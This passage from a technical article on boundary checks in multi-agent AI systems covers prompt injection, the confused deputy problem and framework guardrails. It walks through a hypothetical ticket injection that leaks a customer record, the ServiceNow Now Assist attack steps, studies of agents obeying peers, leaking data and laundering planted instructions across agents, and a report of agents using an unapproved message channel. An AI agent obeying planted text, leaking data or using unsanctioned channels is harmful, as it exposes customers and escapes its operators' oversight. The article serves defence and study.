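# Validating inputs and outputs at the boundaries between AI agents and applications

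## Agents, messages and the boundaries between them

Boundary validation means checking data and requests as they pass from one part of a software system to another. In software with several AI agents, these boundaries lie between the agents, between an agent and its tools or stored records, and between one company's agents and another's. Such systems are already in commercial use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists deployments in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones, where the built-in assistant passes requests to agents inside individual apps.

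Any message that crosses a boundary may carry an instruction that an outsider planted, or private data that the receiver should not have. Errors can also occur without an attacker. An agent that summarises a customer's request can leave out an essential condition, and every later agent then works from the incomplete summary.

### Agents, tool calls and orchestrators

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot look up an order or send an email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions and tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Willison, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, similarly describes the agents in OpenAI's programming library as models with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and access to specific tools.

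In this loop, the application sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary code reads the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the text so far. The model continues from this longer text, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer. The model never executes anything itself, so ordinary code could always inspect a request before it takes effect. A drawback is that whatever a tool returns becomes part of what the model reads next.

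Many applications connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits. The application that runs the model, called the host, creates a separate client for each connection to a server, which offers tools or data. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces the security boundaries, so much of the checking is left to whoever builds the host.

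The same announcement includes a sample tool call whose core is `{"name":"search","arguments":{"q":"otters"}}`. The call also gives the name and version of the calling application. Since the July 2026 version, the tool's name also appears in a header, so a gateway can read it without opening the message. Nothing in the sample shows whose text led the model to search for otters.

Larger applications split the work among several agents. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task and sends the parts to other agents, each with its own instructions and tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent where they can, because dividing the work too early creates more prompts, logs and places that need approval.

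### How work passes from one agent to another

In a handoff, one agent passes a task, with its context, to another. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent at a support desk can hand the conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent, which then writes the next reply. Developers can filter the history passed to the new agent or attach structured fields to it, but OpenAI treats both as advanced options.

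An agent can instead call another agent as a tool. The calling agent stays in charge of the final answer and gives the specialist a bounded job, such as summarising a document. The specialist's output comes back like a search result or a database row. The specialist sees less of the conversation this way, and the caller receives a finished product, possibly without seeing any of the material behind it.

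When the other agent belongs to a different company or runs on different software, the two sides need a common format. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents on different systems discover each other and exchange tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, the first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. The two sides communicate through messages, and an artifact is the task's output. A remote agent may call its own tools over MCP while working on a task it received over A2A.

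Messages and artifacts consist of parts. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* allows a part to hold text, the raw bytes of a file, a web address that points to a file, or arbitrary structured data. Each message has a role field, whose two usable values show only whether the message went from client to server or from server to client. A client message that relays a stranger's words therefore has the same role, "user", as one that the client's own staff wrote.

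The remote agent is opaque, meaning that the caller can see its messages but not its internal steps. Ghumare writes that the caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but no view of the tools, memory, model or plan behind them. This is deliberate, as an early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* set the goal of exchanging information "without needing access to each other's internal state". Companies can thus cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but each can examine only the other's messages. The remote agent can also pause a task to ask for more input, so the caller may receive requests as well as answers.

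Agents can also pass work without addressing each other. One agent writes a note in a customer's file, adds a job to a queue or saves a fact to long-term memory, and another agent reads the entry an hour or a month later. Unless the application keeps a record, the second agent cannot tell who wrote the entry or what the writer had been reading at the time. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation for software security, lists memory and context poisoning separately from insecure communication between agents in its top ten risks for agentic applications. It mentions poisoned memory that changed behaviour long after the initial interaction.

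### Input validation and output encoding in ordinary software

Programmers have for decades checked data at boundaries, testing it before a program uses it, which is called input validation. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists properties to test, including size, type and conformity to the expected syntax. For example, a program should reject a date field that doesn't contain a date, or an order for a negative number of boilers. The business software company SAP separates syntactic checks from checks of the business context, such as the status of an order. Some of these checks catch honest mistakes. Validation also defends against attacks in which a website accepts malicious input and inadvertently runs it as code, as MDN's *Input validation* explains.

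Output encoding protects the program that receives data, such as a browser or database. Before sending the data, the sending program rewrites any characters that the receiver would treat as commands, so the receiver handles them as plain text. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends this wherever a page must display data exactly as a user typed it. The right encoding depends on how the receiver will use the data, so OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data* recommends different methods for web pages and database queries.

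Databases have a still cleaner remedy, the parameterised query. Suppose a program looks up customers by surname and builds each query by pasting the surname into a line of SQL, the standard language for database queries. In SQL an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so if the surname is O'Brien, the database takes "Brien" for part of the command. An attacker can exploit the same flaw to read or change the database by typing SQL instead of a surname, an attack called SQL injection. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot, as in `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`, and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever the user types as a surname to search for, never as part of the command.

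### Why these methods do not carry over whole

A language model has no such slot. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, treats this as the central difference between the two problems. David C also warns that experienced web developers often misjudge prompt injection because it resembles a problem they already know how to fix.

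Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the application and plants the text where the application will later read it. In David C's example, a recruitment tool asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, which the model treats as a command rather than data. Prompt injection came first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications, for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes, however, that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

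Output encoding runs into the same difficulty. It works for SQL and HTML because they give special meaning to a short list of characters, all of which a program can neutralise. English has no such list, since almost any sentence can serve as an instruction in the right place. Researchers have tried to separate instructions from data by marking which passages are data, training models to rank instructions above anything in the data, and building detectors. David C accepts that such techniques can make attacks harder, but sees them as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish instructions from data. He is most wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Judging from how current models work, he concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

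Ordinary validation still has plenty to do in these systems, because much of what agents exchange is structured. A deterministic check is one that ordinary code carries out, with the same verdict on the same input. Code can confirm that a customer number has the right number of digits, and also that it belongs to the person who opened the ticket. A semantic check tests what a message means, and usually needs a language model or a trained classifier. Whether a paragraph in a ticket is a complaint or an attempt to steer the agent is a semantic question. (SAP uses "semantic" for business rules in code, which are deterministic checks in the sense used here.)

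Many agent frameworks offer both as guardrails, their term for checks on an agent's input, output or tool use. A semantic check is vulnerable because the model doing the checking also reads the attacker's text. Willison remarked that parts of OpenAI's guardrails looked like "trying to solve AI security problems with more AI", and David C wants designs to rest more on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. But code cannot judge whether a summary has kept the customer's meaning, so deterministic checks alone will miss such errors.

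### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

A trust boundary, or boundary for short, is any point where data or a request passes between agents, tools, stores or applications that should not trust each other fully. A boundary check tests a message at that point before the receiver uses it. AWS's *Design principles* for agent systems reject drawing a single boundary around the application and treating everything inside as safe. They call for the same suspicion towards user input, memory reads, tool inputs and outputs, and messages between agents. "The agent itself is not a trust boundary," AWS adds. Text does not become safe by passing through an agent, even one the company built itself.

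The danger grows when the receiver has rights that the sender lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler the right to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

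The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with authority "stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, with no way to keep the two apart. He considered having the compiler screen file names but found no rule that worked, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories, someone might have a legitimate reason to write to the billing file, and that file was not the only sensitive one in its directory.

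An agent that can search a customer database is in much the same position as the compiler, but it is easier to mislead because any text it reads can mislead it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's tools can do.

### A support application with five agents

A company that sells and repairs boilers might handle its support tickets with five agents, four of its own and one that a parts supplier runs.

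| Agent | Job | What it can reach | How work gets to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Plans each case and assigns the parts | The other four agents and the shared case file | Starts when a new ticket arrives |
| Ticket reader | Summarises what the customer wants | The ticket store | The orchestrator calls it as a tool |
| Records agent | Looks up customers and their orders | The whole customer database, through MCP | The orchestrator calls it as a tool |
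| Notification agent | Writes to customers | The email service and the case file | A handoff from the orchestrator |
| Supplier's agent | Answers questions about spare parts | Unknown to the company | A2A |

An outsider opens a ticket through the public web form and asks whether a replacement pump is in stock. Further down, the outsider asks whatever software processes the ticket to send someone else's record, that of customer 2071, with the reply. Suppose there are no boundary checks and each model acts on the text it receives. A given model might well ignore the request at the first attempt. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attacks, and a public form lets them try repeatedly.

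The ticket is plain text of ordinary length from a well-formed email address, and the store saves it. The orchestrator calls the ticket reader, which fetches the ticket, and the planted passage enters the reader's context along with the question about the pump. The reader's summary lists two requests, to check the stock of a pump and to include the details of customer 2071 in the reply. This list crosses the next boundary as a message from one of the company's own agents, with none of the outsider's wording left in it.

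The orchestrator receives the list as a tool result and turns each item into a job. It calls the records agent with one argument, 2071, which is a real customer number in the right format. The records agent passes the number to the database server in a valid parameterised query. Because the records agent serves every customer, it has permission to read every customer's file. The database returns a name, a home address, a telephone number and an order history. The records agent has become a confused deputy, using its own access for the outsider's purpose.

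The record goes back to the orchestrator, which saves it in the shared case file. The orchestrator then sends the supplier's agent a query about the pump, with the case file attached as context. Customer 2071's details have now left the company, which cannot see what the supplier's agent does with them. The supplier's agent returns an artifact reporting that the pump is in stock. This is also text from outside, and the orchestrator adds it to the case file unchanged.

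The orchestrator then hands the case to the notification agent. The file contains an answer about a pump, along with a customer record to include in the reply. The agent puts both in an email and sends it to the address on the ticket, which belongs to the outsider.

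## Why checks at the user's end miss attacks and errors inside the system

The boiler company could place one check on its web form and another on the emails it sends to customers. The form check would try to judge whether any part of the outsider's ticket addresses an agent. It might catch the request for customer 2071's record, but the outsider can keep rewording it. The email check would receive a polite reply containing a stock answer and a customer's details. Customers often ask for their own details, so the wording alone gives no sign of a problem. To catch the leak, the check would have to know whose record it is and who opened the ticket.

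Even a perfect email check would run too late, because the record would already have gone to the supplier's agent. A check on the records agent's lookup would have stopped both leaks, because it would have run before the database returned anything.

### The ServiceNow Now Assist case

A similar attack worked on Now Assist, the AI platform of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing support tickets and other internal work. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, found that a user with few rights could exploit Now Assist agents to obtain a record that the user could not open directly. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported the finding in November 2025.

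Now Assist agents can find and call each other even if no developer has placed them in the same workflow. AppOmni traced this ability to three defaults. Both language models that customers could choose supported discovery between agents. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team. Each agent also became discoverable when it was published. When a job needed another agent, a background component searched the team for the most suitable one.

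Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello also created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection stayed on.

1. The low-privileged user opened a ticket and put a passage in its description field for any agent that might read it. The passage told the agent to copy the description of another ticket, which the user had no right to see, into this one. It also suggested calling on other agents if necessary.
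2. The administrator set the ticket-reading agent to work on the new ticket, an ordinary request.
3. The agent read the planted passage along with the rest of the ticket and treated it as part of the job. It could not update records itself, so the platform brought in the record-management agent.
4. The second agent opened the forbidden ticket and copied its text into the user's ticket. Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator, so the platform allowed both actions.
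5. The low-privileged user opened the ticket and read the stolen text.

In other tests, Costello induced agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

A check on the administrator's request would have found nothing, because the request was harmless. The stolen text went into a database field, so a filter on the agent's reply could have missed it too. The platform checked the administrator's access rights because the agent ran with the authority of whoever started it, which is another case of the confused deputy. Ordinary code at the handoff between the two agents, however, could have detected that the task concerned one ticket and the request named another. It could also have blocked the copying of restricted text into a ticket whose owner had no right to read the original.

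ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. This reply has some merit, since customers control all the settings involved. AppOmni found that the attack works only when tools run without a person's approval. It recommends supervising any tool that can change records or send email, and putting agents in separate teams so that a harmless agent cannot call a powerful one. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors these agents. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, lists the case as risk research, not as an incident.

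### Commands that arrive from another agent

The record-management agent acted on a request that came through another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models are less careful with requests from other agents than with requests from people or documents. They gave 18 language models a tool for running commands on a computer and tried to make each model install malware. The instruction to do so came from the user, from hidden text in a document the agent looked up, or from a peer agent that had read such a document.

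| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| A peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Whenever a document or a peer agent successfully delivered the command, the system still answered the user's original question correctly, so a check on the final answer would have passed every one of these runs.

The percentages overstate how often a single attempt works, because Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the attack up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. Most of the models failed all three tests, so their results give little evidence of special trust in other agents. The evidence for such trust comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which refused the command when it came from a document but ran it when it came from another agent. (Llama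 4 also refused it from the user.) But the agent that received that command was set up only to carry out what the calling agent sent, so it may have been following its instructions more than trusting another agent. Either way, an agent built to obey the orchestrator will not catch the orchestrator's mistakes.

The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with a narrower tool, meant only for checking a network connection. Attacks from users and documents still worked, because the models added the malicious command to the network address. The peer attack failed, because the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. But the peer attack worked again with a file-search tool that can launch other programs. For the network tool, ordinary input validation would have been more dependable, since code can reject anything that isn't a network address.

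The model versions date from November 2024 to July 2025, and newer models may well refuse more of these commands. Two earlier papers are now mainly of historical interest. In one of them, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted text that told each agent to copy it into its own output. The text spread between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents even when each agent received only part of the conversation. In some of the attacks, the last agent left the copied text out of its answer, so the user saw no sign of it. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it cut the success rate by only 5% on its own, but helped a great deal when combined with other defences.

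In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an "agent-in-the-middle", an attacker that could only intercept and alter the messages going to one agent. It did not change the agents themselves or the user's request. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every setting and more than 70% in most.

### Private data in internal messages

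Agents also share too much information when nobody is attacking them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent while arranging an appointment, then returned a clean confirmation to the user.

To measure how common this is, the researchers wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task included 29 private fields, and the agents needed about three of them. Any other private field that appeared in a message, shared memory or the final answer counted as a leak. The researchers ran the tasks on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

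With two agents, private data leaked through the final answer in 27.2% of runs, through shared memory in 46.7% and through messages between the agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked inside the system but the final answer was clean. The paper calls this the share of violations that an output check misses, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Of the runs with any leak, about 60% had a clean final answer.

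A single agent leaked private information in its final answer in 43.2% of runs, more often than the multi-agent system did. A company that audited only final answers would therefore conclude that splitting the work among agents had improved privacy.

Attacks made little difference to these figures. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs under the strongest attacks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the leaks to the way agents tend to exchange the full context of a task, much as the boiler company's orchestrator attaches the whole case file to a question about a pump. The models, which are now old, differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of internal messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% of final answers and 96.2% of internal messages.

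A leak here means that an agent broke a rule against sharing more than necessary, and most such leaks are not breaches. If both agents belong to one company and nobody else can read the logs, the harm may be slight. The smaller test of tool calls is more worrying, because data sent to an external tool leaves the system. Across 100 tasks per model, agents passed private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

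El Yagoubi and colleagues then tested several defences on a separate set of tasks without attackers. Filtering the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. Adding privacy instructions to the agents' prompts reduced leaks in the final answer to 19% and internal leaks to 29%. None of the four agent frameworks they examined filtered internal messages by default.

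They also built a trial filter inside the system that masked any private field the receiver did not need. Across 120 tasks, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Leaks in the final answer stayed at about 8%, so a system also needs a filter on its final answers. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the masked data. The filter also relied on the benchmark's list of the fields each task required, which a company would not have.

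### How far inner checks reduce attacks

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested inner checks against deliberate attacks. Their system had six agents that analysed financial documents and were instructed in their prompts to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers listed 14 attack routes and wrote 50 attack texts for each. They ran every route on three models from 2024 and reported the highest of the three success rates.

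They then added four defences. Each message between agents carried a digital signature and a record of its origin. A filter at every agent's boundary checked each message's structure and length and looked for hidden instructions. Each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitor watched for unusual message patterns.

| Where the attack entered | Routes | Prompt instructions only | All four defences |
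|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Attacks through the user's input, the only ones that would pass through a check at the user's end, had the lowest success rate to begin with. The defences also complemented each other. On its own, the boundary filter cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5% but made no difference to attacks through messages. Signing cut the success rate of attacks through messages to 2.8% but left the rate for tool outputs at 43%. The limits on tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, because a gateway enforced them regardless of the model's output.

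Paul and Nandy report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 4.2% figure does not quite fit their results, since the four rates in the last column average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes. The reduction is large either way, but they did not adapt the attacks to the new defences. They had reworked failed attack texts to get past the prompt instructions, and then used the same fixed set against the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. I would therefore treat 4.2% as a lower bound on the attack success rate.

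The added delay was small, at 225 milliseconds on a 4.8-second job with 15 messages between agents. The filter's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of 15-message jobs would trigger at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy do not report how many legitimate tasks the system still completed.

### Whether securing each agent would be enough

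The agents in most of these experiments had weak protection or none. One could object that inner checks only make up for that weakness, and that messages between agents would be safe if every agent resisted injection.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CaMeL, one of the stronger defences for a single agent. CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. Text hidden in the data can affect what the program handles but cannot add a step to it.

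Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent had it. The objection is mostly right, at least for the attacks in this benchmark. All the remaining successful attacks crossed a boundary between agents, and a protocol that kept instructions and data apart at those boundaries reduced the success rate to 0.0%. With the protocol, agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

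One of the paper's examples shows how an attack can pass through agents that are each secure. A user asks an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to also send the data to an outside email address. The database agent fetches the records and the orchestrator has them summarised, but the planted instruction changes neither agent's plan. The orchestrator then pastes the summary, which still contains the instruction, into a request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model follows the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

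Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it moves from one agent to the next. Each agent had applied its own rule correctly. They also argue formally that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, the problem affects any such hierarchy in which some tool returns untrusted data. Protecting the individual agents more carefully would not remove it, because the receiver needs information about which parts of a message came from outside, and only the sender's side has it.

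### Agents that are opaque or already deceived

A company can only secure the agents it controls, so the boiler company can't install CaMeL in the supplier's agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that compromised third-party components can be very hard to detect in agent systems. It advises strictly controlling handoffs and monitoring internal processes as well as inputs and outputs. This expert advice isn't backed by measurements, but it fits the experimental results.

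The boiler company can still limit what it exchanges with the supplier's agent. It can send a part number instead of the whole case file, so that customer 2071's details never leave the company. It can also require the reply to contain only a part number and a quantity, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. Neither measure lets the company verify that the pump is in stock.

Once an attacker has deceived an agent, the agent's account of its task is no longer reliable. The ticket reader reports that the customer wants customer 2071's details. If the orchestrator asked it to confirm this, it would probably give the same answer, because it would be relying on the same ticket. A useful check has to use information that did not come from the deceived agent. The ticket store records who opened the ticket, and the database records who customer 2071 is. Code in front of the lookup can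 compare the two identities and refuse the request if they differ, without having to determine whether anyone planted an instruction.

The same comparison would catch an accidental error, such as a customer number that an agent copied wrongly. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a chain of agents in which one invents a result after a partial failure and the later ones accept it as true. A check against the original source could catch the invented result before other agents build on it.

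Some errors would still get through. Suppose a genuine customer asks for a pump that fits an older boiler, and the ticket reader leaves out the boiler's age. The customer number is right, the lookup is legitimate and the supplier's answer is accurate, but the customer receives a pump that does not fit.

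## Listing the boundaries and choosing where each check runs

A comparison at the lookup would have protected customer 2071's record, but only if someone had noticed that the lookup was a boundary. Even a small application has more boundaries than its developers can remember, so the first step is to write them down.

The inventory has one row for each direction of each crossing. Each row gives the sender, the receiver, the data that passes, everyone who can write to that data, the worst action it can lead to and the check that guards the crossing. An empty last column means the crossing has no check.

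AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* asks for much the same. It belongs to the Agentic AI Lens, a set of review questions for companies that build agents. It lists five kinds of input to an agent: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved outside content and memory reads. The outputs it lists are replies to users, messages to other agents, memory writes and audit logs. Developers easily forget the audit logs, which hold copies of private data. The lens grades companies on five levels. A company at the lowest level checks at most what users type. A company at the third has mapped every agent's inputs and assigned a check to each. AWS describes the upper levels largely in terms of its own products, but a company can do the mapping without them.

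The column listing who can write takes the most care, because the sender is rarely the only author. For example, anyone who opens a ticket can influence the ticket reader's summary. A practical rule is to count everyone who can write what a sender reads as a writer of what it sends. The orchestrator reads ticket summaries, customer records and the supplier's replies, so strangers, customers and the supplier can all influence what it sends to the notification agent. A writer loses this influence over the wording only where a check allows no free text, for instance by passing on only a stock quantity.

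The worst action depends on what the receiver and the agents after it can do. The ticket reader can only read tickets, but its summary can trigger a database lookup and an email because the orchestrator acts on it.

### Counting the crossings

If all five of the boiler company's agents can address each other, each has four possible receivers, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 directed routes. If all work passes through the orchestrator, each of the other four agents has one route to it and one from it, which makes 8. For n agents, one of them the orchestrator, there are n(n − 1) routes when all can address each other and 2(n − 1) when all work passes through the orchestrator. Ten agents would have 90 routes in the first case and 18 in the second.

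AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* recommends enforcing such limits in the network as well as in the application. It groups agents into trust zones by role, capability and risk, and allows messages between zones only along documented paths. If a company runs all its agents in one zone, a problem with one agent can spread to the others before anyone understands its extent.

A hub reduces the number of places to check, but text can still travel between any two agents in two steps. The outsider's request reached the notification agent from the ticket reader even though there was no direct route between them. Everything also passes through the orchestrator's context, so a deceived orchestrator can misuse all the other agents.

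The eight routes leave out the stores, tools and outside applications. Suppose new tickets wait in a queue, a list from which the orchestrator takes the next job when it is free. Suppose also the supplier's agent reports the result of a slow stock check through a webhook, a web address where the company's software receives updates. The application then has at least eleven more crossings. Four connect the shared case file with the orchestrator and the notification agent, and two connect the records agent with the database. The other five run from the web form to the ticket store, from the store to the ticket reader, from the queue to the orchestrator, from the webhook to the orchestrator, and from the notification agent to the email service.

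Some of the most important rows look like this:

| From | To | Data | Who can write to it | Worst action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket store | Ticket reader | A customer's own words | Anyone who opens a ticket | The reader reports a planted request as the customer's need | Mark the text as coming from outside |
| Ticket queue | Orchestrator | A ticket number | Any program with access to the queue | Work starts on a forged or repeated job | Verify the sender and refuse numbers already handled |
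| Ticket reader | Orchestrator | A list of requests | Anyone who opens a ticket | The orchestrator assigns a job that the customer has no right to | Accept only listed kinds of request |
| Records agent | Customer database | A customer number | Anyone who opens a ticket | The database returns another customer's record | Compare the number with the ticket's owner |
| Customer database | Records agent | Names, addresses and orders | Staff, and customers who edit their own details | Text in an address field steers the agent | Return only the fields that the job needs |
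| Orchestrator | Supplier's agent | A question about a part | Anyone who opens a ticket | Private data leaves the company | Send only a part number and a quantity |
| Supplier's webhook | Orchestrator | A stock report | The supplier, and anyone who finds the address | A false report or planted instruction enters the case file | Verify the sender and accept only a part number and a quantity |
| Case file | Notification agent | Everything saved about the case | All of these people, indirectly | Old planted text affects a new email | Record the source of each entry |
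| Notification agent | Email service | An address and a message | All of these people, indirectly | A customer's details go to a stranger | Confirm that the data belongs to the recipient |

The case file also serves as the application's memory. If a stranger plants text in the first case and the company reopens the file when a customer writes again six months later, that text reaches the notification agent. A check on the web form would find nothing because the new ticket is harmless.

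AWS advises companies to set the strictness of each check by likelihood and impact, because filters that are too broad annoy users until teams weaken them or switch them off. For the boiler company, the lookup and the email come first because strangers can influence both and either can expose a customer's data. The queue is less urgent, since only the company's own programs can write to it.

### Routes and senders that the plans leave out

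An inventory based only on design documents will miss routes that exist in the running system. In the ServiceNow case, default settings let agents find each other although no developer had connected them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July had used a message channel nobody had approved. A company should therefore compare its inventory with its network logs and with the permissions each agent actually holds, and treat any traffic missing from the inventory as a fault to investigate. AWS says a common problem is that companies monitor the health of individual agents but ignore the traffic between them, so unexpected paths go unnoticed.

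A row can also name the wrong sender. Entry ASI07 in OWASP's top ten for agentic applications covers insecure communication between agents, which it defines as exchanges that lack proper authentication, integrity or semantic validation. An attacker might alter an unencrypted message, replay an old one that delegated a task, or misdirect the traffic agents use to discover each other. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the project behind the list, gives an example with A2A in *Agentic Security*. The attacker copies a real agent's description and registers a fake agent under it, and other agents then send their instructions to the fake one. OWASP's remedies include secure channels, signed messages, timestamps and unique session identifiers that expose replays, and a fixed protocol version.

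Most of these remedies verify that the named sender sent the message. The ticket reader's summary would pass these checks, because the ticket reader wrote it and nobody altered it in transit. Only semantic validation, which the remedies cover least, would help with its contents. OWASP covers the planted request under another entry, agent goal hijack (ASI01), which includes instructions that arrive in another agent's output. A company that followed only ASI07 could sign every internal message and still send customer 2071's record to a stranger.

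### Guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

Once a check is in the inventory, the company has to decide where to run it. One option is inside the agent framework. Most frameworks have hooks, points where the framework calls the developer's own code, such as just before a tool runs. Code that wraps every call this way is often called middleware. It can use the agent's state and the conversation so far, which programs outside the framework usually lack. But frameworks differ in which boundary crossings have hooks.

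OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out the rules for the Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents. The last column shows how they apply to the boiler company.

| Guardrail | Where it runs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Only on the first agent in the chain | Text that an agent fetches later, such as the ticket or the supplier's reply |
| Output | Only on the agent that produces the final output | Anything that leaves earlier, such as the query to the supplier |
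| Tool | On the function tools to which a developer attaches it | Any tool without a guardrail, and the handoff to the notification agent |

An input guardrail on the orchestrator would receive the notice that a ticket had arrived, but not the ticket's text, which the ticket reader fetches later. An output guardrail on the orchestrator would not run, because the notification agent finishes the job. An output guardrail on the notification agent would check that agent's closing text only after the email tool had sent the email.

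Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail rejects the input. A developer can set `runInParallel` to `false` to make the guardrail finish before the agent starts, which is slower but is the only setting that makes it a true boundary check.

Tool guardrails run before and after each tool call. They can allow the call, reject it with a message to the agent or stop the whole run. They work on function tools, which wrap the developer's own code, but not on built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands or editing files. According to a copy of the documentation for the Python version, also titled *Guardrails*, they also do not cover handoffs or hosted tools, including the hosted MCP tool. Developers cannot attach them directly when using the library's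 standard function to turn an agent into a tool.

These exceptions would affect the boiler company, because its records agent reaches the customer database through MCP. If the company used OpenAI's hosted MCP tool, no tool guardrail would run on the lookup, so it would have to wrap the lookup in its own function tool or check it elsewhere. Requests for human approval have wider coverage, since a tool that needs approval pauses the run even after a handoff or when one agent has called another as a tool.

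OpenAI also offers a separate Guardrails library that places some checks automatically. It checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, but for personal data only at the agent's input and output. If the orchestrator used a tool to send its question to the supplier's agent, that call could include a customer's address without a personal-data check.

### Google's Agent Development Kit and Pydantic AI

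Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has hooks at more points and calls them callbacks. *Types of Callbacks* in the ADK documentation lists callbacks before and after each agent, model call and tool call, and others for errors. If a callback before a step returns a result, ADK uses that result and skips the step; otherwise the step goes ahead. A callback on the records agent could therefore refuse a job before the agent began, even in the middle of a chain, whereas OpenAI's input guardrails can do this only for the first agent.

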